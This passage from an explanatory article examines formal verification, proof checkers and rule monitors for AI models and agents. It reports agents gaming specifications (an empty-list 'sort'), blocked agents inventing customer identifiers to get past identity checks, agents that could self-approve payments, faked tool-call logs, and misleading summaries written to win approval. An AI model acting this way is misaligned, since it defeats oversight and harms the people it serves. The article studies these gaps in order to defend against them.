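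Critics reply that modelling is the hard part, where decades of expert work have left large gaps, and that AI able to fill them may arrive only after the dangers it is supposed to prevent. Recent progress weakens the timing objection, since general AI models have improved faster than Dalrymple expected. However, mistakes in a world model are harder to detect than mistakes in a proof. A proof checker rejects a faulty proof whoever wrote it, but no comparable program can detect that a world model leaves out a cause of accidents. Ammann therefore expects people's attention to shift towards the specifications and assumptions, and part of her programme is meant to help them find hidden assumptions and unusual cases. She lists how much AI can help as an open question, since that depends on how reliable and well-intentioned the AI systems turn out to be.

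## Checking an AI's output instead of the AI

Some uses of AI don't require a proof about the network. If a model's output is a program, a mathematical proof or a plan, a small trusted program called a checker can accept or reject it, so people don't have to trust the model. Checkers for neural-network proofs already do this with the output of large verifiers, and a checker can do the same with the output of a language model with billions of weights.

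This helps because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but checking 83 and 97 takes one multiplication. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, argues that formal proof suits language models for this reason. A model can act as a "tireless, fallible generator of candidates". Its mistakes waste time, but a working checker never accepts them as proofs.

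A proof about a network f has the form "for every x in D, P(f(x))". A checker C supports a different statement:

if C accepts the output y for the input x, then P(x, y).

The network doesn't appear in this statement, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the network's size or training. If the model produces nothing acceptable, the user gets no answer. A guardrail such as Llama Guard 3 also accepts or rejects outputs, but it misses many unsafe ones. A sound checker never accepts an output that violates P, though it can still accept a bad output if P is wrong.

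### A sorting function that returns nothing

Suppose someone asks a model for a function that sorts a list of numbers, together with a proof that the function is correct. Their specification is that no number in the output y is larger than a later one:

yᵢ ≤ yⱼ whenever i < j.

The model writes a function that ignores its input and returns an empty list. An empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order, so the function meets the specification for every input. The proof is very short, and the checker correctly accepts it.

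The obvious fixes to the specification also leave gaps. If the output must also have the same length as the input, the function can still return (0, 0, 0) for (3, 1, 2). If the two lists must also contain the same values, it can still return (1, 1, 2) for (2, 2, 1). The specification is complete only when it requires the output to be a permutation of the input, so that every number appears exactly as often as before.

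A human programmer is unlikely to submit the empty-list function by accident, but developers who train a model by rewarding it for accepted proofs also reward it for finding gaps like this one. Donaldson warns that a proof checker cannot catch a mistake in the specification, including its definitions, and recommends reviewing and testing specifications carefully. Here one test is enough to reveal the mistake, because the specification allows the empty list as the sorted version of (3, 1, 2), which is obviously wrong.

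### How well models write specifications

If a model writes the specification as well as the code, it matters how often it gets the specification right. In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 164 small programming problems. Each model received a description of the problem and a correct program, and had to write a specification in the language of Rocq, a proof assistant. People use proof assistants to write proofs that a computer can check.

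One of the problems is to sort every third number in a list and leave the others in place. The specification the researchers wrote by hand requires that the output be a permutation of the input, that the other numbers stay where they were, and that the numbers in every third position be in order. Without the permutation condition, a function could satisfy the specification by putting a zero in every third position.

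The researchers tested each specification on correct pairs of inputs and outputs, an average of about 756 per problem, and on ten wrong outputs per problem, produced by programs with deliberate errors. For each correct pair, Gemini 3 Pro Preview had up to three attempts to prove in Rocq that the specification allowed it. A specification passed the final stage if Gemini proved this for every correct pair and for none of the wrong outputs.

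| Author of the specification | Valid Rocq | Passed the first correct pair | Passed the final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 78.0% | 61.0% | 28.0% |
| GPT-5 | 67.1% | 46.3% | 15.2% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 59.8% | 45.1% | 14.6% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 12.2% | 4.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.5% | 15.2% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 7.9% | 4.3% | 1.2% |

Some of the 72 per cent of Gemini's specifications that failed may have been correct. With the same prover, only 30.5 per cent of the specifications written by human experts passed all the correct pairs (50 problems, against 46 for Gemini's own specifications), although the experts had reviewed one another's work. Most of the human specifications that failed probably did so because Gemini couldn't find the proofs, and the same must be true of some of the models' specifications. Yang and colleagues stress that a successful proof is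 reliable evidence, but a failed attempt may be due to either the specification or the prover.

Every specification that passed all the correct pairs also passed the test with wrong outputs. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a specification failed that test only if Gemini noticed that it allowed a wrong output and proved it. Ten wrong outputs is also a small sample, and the faulty sorting specification would pass unless one of them happened to be in order. The researchers could prove only 31 per cent of the passing specifications equivalent to the human ones, though others may be equivalent, since the prover can fail to find a proof.

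All six models date from late 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. But the problems are short exercises that come with a correct program, and a specification for a bank's payment system would be much harder to write.

### Proofs written by AI

Most software used to go without formal verification because proofs took too much work to write. The standard example is seL4, an operating-system kernel, which is the core program that controls a computer's memory and hardware. According to Donaldson, seL4 has 8,700 lines of C code, and its proofs and supporting material come to about 200,000 lines. After the developers added one feature, updating the proofs took about a person-year.

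Donaldson thinks AI may change this, and describes the best models of late 2025 as a step change in formal proof. With AI assistance, he completed a sizeable proof in Lean, another proof assistant, which he had never used before. This is one researcher's experience, not a measurement, and he works on Keystone, a project funded by ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme that depends on AI being good at formal proof.

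Keystone aims to build formally verified software for running language models as a service. Donaldson points out that this software has an unusually clear specification, because the next token is a well-defined mathematical function of the weights and the earlier tokens. If Keystone succeeds, it would narrow the gap between the network in the proof and the one that runs, but it would not establish that the network's answers are good.

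OpenAI's mathematical results show the difference a checker makes. In February 2026 the company published attempts at ten research-level problems, without formal proofs. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledged that the correctness of such attempts is hard to establish without expert review. At least five were probably correct, but experts found an error in one that the company had been confident about, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*.

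In August, OpenAI released ten more results, this time all with Lean proofs. Quartz (2026) reports that the files contain no "sorry", the word that marks an unproved step in Lean. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that the company's model produced the arguments, its staff helped to formalise them, and the company takes responsibility for their correctness.

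The release of 6 October was much larger and only partly checked. OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. About 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). OpenAI acknowledges that proofs without a formal check may contain errors (International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*).

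On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, which cites Retraction Watch. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* adds that OpenAI found the error in an internal audit, and that the error invalidated the argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used.

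Lean would have rejected a proof that depended on the wrong sign. Without a formal proof, readers have to rely on experts, who may be unable to follow the argument. *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026) describes a mathematician who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

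A Lean proof spares readers from checking the argument, but they still have to read the theorem statement and its definitions. Familiar notation can be misleading. For natural numbers, Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0, so a formula copied from a textbook may mean something else in Lean. Readers should also check that the files don't add axioms, because Lean accepts anything that follows from an axiom, even if the axiom is false.

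### Bugs in verified software

A verified system can still fail even when its proof is correct. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) examined three older verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, each of which runs on several machines that have to keep their data consistent. Code review and testing revealed 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers or give clients wrong results.

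None of the 16 bugs found were in the verified protocols. Eleven were in unverified code that connected the verified part to the network, the disk and the operating system, and that did not behave as the proofs assumed. Three were in specifications. One of IronFleet's, for example, did not require the system to carry out each client's request exactly once, so a server that carried out the same request twice could still have been proved correct. The last two were in the verification tools, one of which could report that a program had passed when the prover had crashed.

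seL4's developers list their assumptions openly. In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009), Klein and colleagues assume that the C compiler is correct, along with about 600 lines of assembly code, the code that starts the machine, the handling of the processor's caches, and the hardware. Later work removed the assumption about the compiler for some processors by checking the compiled program itself. The proofs also require that devices able to write directly to memory are switched off or trusted. The physical attacks on TEEs show that the assumption about hardware can fail as well.

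Whether proof or testing finds an error depends largely on where the error is. Klein and colleagues report that testing and use had found 16 defects in seL4's C code, which the proof covered, before the proof work found another 144. Fonseca and colleagues found their 16 bugs through review and testing, and all 16 were outside the reach of the proofs for the systems they studied. They also built a toolkit for testing the boundary between verified and unverified code, which could detect 13 of the 16 automatically.

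Testing also finds errors in verification tools. Donaldson describes how a program that generates random C programs exposed 50 bugs in Frama-C, a tool for analysing C code. Frama-C in turn exposed bugs in the generator. Random testing has also found bugs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. If Dafny's compiler translates a verified program wrongly, the guarantee no longer holds for the program that runs, and rereading the source code or the proof won't reveal the fault.

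Donaldson's group tested commercial tools that chip designers rely on to check whether two descriptions of a chip are equivalent before approving a design. The group first found cases where a tool wrongly reported that two designs were not equivalent and gave an incorrect value for what one of them computes. They then used the tool to try to prove that the design produces this value, and it often succeeded, so an error that had looked harmless led to a false proof.

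Donaldson is nevertheless not fully convinced that bugs in verification tools are very dangerous in practice. That seems reasonable when people write the proofs, because few of them would trigger such a bug by chance and then rely on the result. An AI system that tries thousands of candidate proofs is more likely to trigger one. It may also write the unverified code around the verified part, where Fonseca and colleagues found most of the bugs.

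### No payment before approval

Developers can apply the same idea to an AI agent by treating each action as a proposal. A program called a monitor checks the action against a set of rules and allows or blocks it. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of rules for agents and of ways to check and enforce them.

Many of these rules concern the order of events, such as "no payment before approval". Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order, expresses this as

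(not pay) W approve,

where W stands for "weak until". The formula means that no payment happens until an approval does, and that no payment ever happens if there is no approval. The monitor only has to remember whether it has seen an approval. If it hasn't, it blocks every payment.

This version of the rule has a gap like the one in the sorting specification. After one approval for £40, the agent may make any number of payments of any size. A better rule would require every payment to match an unused approval for the same recipient and amount.

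To enforce the better rule, the monitor needs to observe the recipient and amount of every payment, including any the agent makes by running its own code instead of using the official payment tool. It also needs to receive approvals directly from the approval system, because an agent that can write "approved" into a log can approve its own payments. A hardware attestation could show that the monitor was running, as with proof-of-guardrail, but not that all payments went through it.

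Some rules can be checked before the agent starts. AgentProof, one of the systems in the survey, analyses agents whose possible steps form a fixed diagram. Of the 18 such workflows it checked, 55 per cent failed a rule about human sign-off. The analysis takes less than a second for diagrams with up to 5,000 steps. Most agents choose their next step as they go, so they have no complete diagram to check, and a monitor has to judge each action when the agent proposes it.

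These checks seem fast, although there is little data. Dantas and colleagues compare the reported overheads of six systems. Only AgentSpec gives a time for each rule, on the order of milliseconds, and none of the 38 studies measured how much longer whole tasks took. For the payment rule, waiting for a person's approval would take far longer than the check.

### Blocking an action and finishing the task

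An agent that is blocked from making a payment may try another way to finish its task. In one study, a monitor blocked up to 94 per cent of unsafe actions by customer-service agents, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of their tasks both safely and correctly. When they couldn't get past an identity check, they invented customer identifiers and kept trying.

Another system, Agent-C, has had better results. It intervenes while the model is writing a tool call and makes the call satisfy the rules. With GPT-5, compliance with the rules rose from 83.7 to 100 per cent, and task completion rose from 66.1 to 70.6 per cent. The two studies used different models, so the method of enforcement may not explain the whole difference. Dantas and colleagues give the evidence for both findings their lowest certainty rating, partly because so few studies support them.

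### From a sentence to a rule

A company's policy is usually written in ordinary language, and someone has to translate it into formulas. Even the payment rule doesn't specify whether an approval expires, whether the person who requested the payment may approve it, or whether a refund counts as a payment.

Small differences in notation matter too. Temporal logic also has an ordinary "until", U, which requires the second event to happen eventually. If the rule used U instead of W, an agent that never pays anyone and never receives an approval would violate it.

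Language models can do the translation, but often get the meaning wrong. Dantas and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal planning language. Of its translations, 96.1 per cent were valid in form, but only 24.8 per cent had the right meaning. The best specially trained model reached 34.2 per cent. Another study, on temporal logic, reported between 44.4 and 86.1 per cent, depending on how its system resolved ambiguities. GPT-4o is an old model, and translating a whole planning problem is harder than translating one rule, so current models may well do better on a payment policy. But a formula with the wrong meaning produces no error message, so somebody has to test it on example sequences of actions, including some it should reject.

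### Harms outside the rules

A rule about the order of an agent's actions can't establish that the details of those actions are true. For example, a rule may require an agent to identify a customer before opening an account. If the agent makes up an identifier and the identity check accepts it, the agent has still followed the rule. A monitor could compare identifiers with a list of real customers, but Dantas and colleagues found no system that does this.

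Rules also depend on accurate labels for actions. If a tool named "update record" can change the bank account to which a supplier's next payment goes, a rule about payments won't stop an agent from using it to redirect money. Developers could use a second model to decide what each action really does, but that model's mistakes would then carry over to the monitor. Logs can also be wrong, as the faked tool calls at OpenAI showed, and a monitor that relied on them would check the wrong command.

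An approval may rest on bad information. An agent could persuade a manager to approve a payment to a fraudulent supplier by leaving the warning signs out of its summary, and the payment would then satisfy even the stricter rule. Ruling out the loss itself would require a world model that covered suppliers and managers.

Bad advice may involve no action that a monitor could block. The fictional investment chatbot that recommends its developer's own shares only writes text, and the customer buys the shares through an ordinary broker. A rule could require the chatbot to show a risk warning first, or forbid it to name certain companies. But to block bad recommendations in general, the monitor would need a definition of bad advice that a computer can check, and nobody has one.
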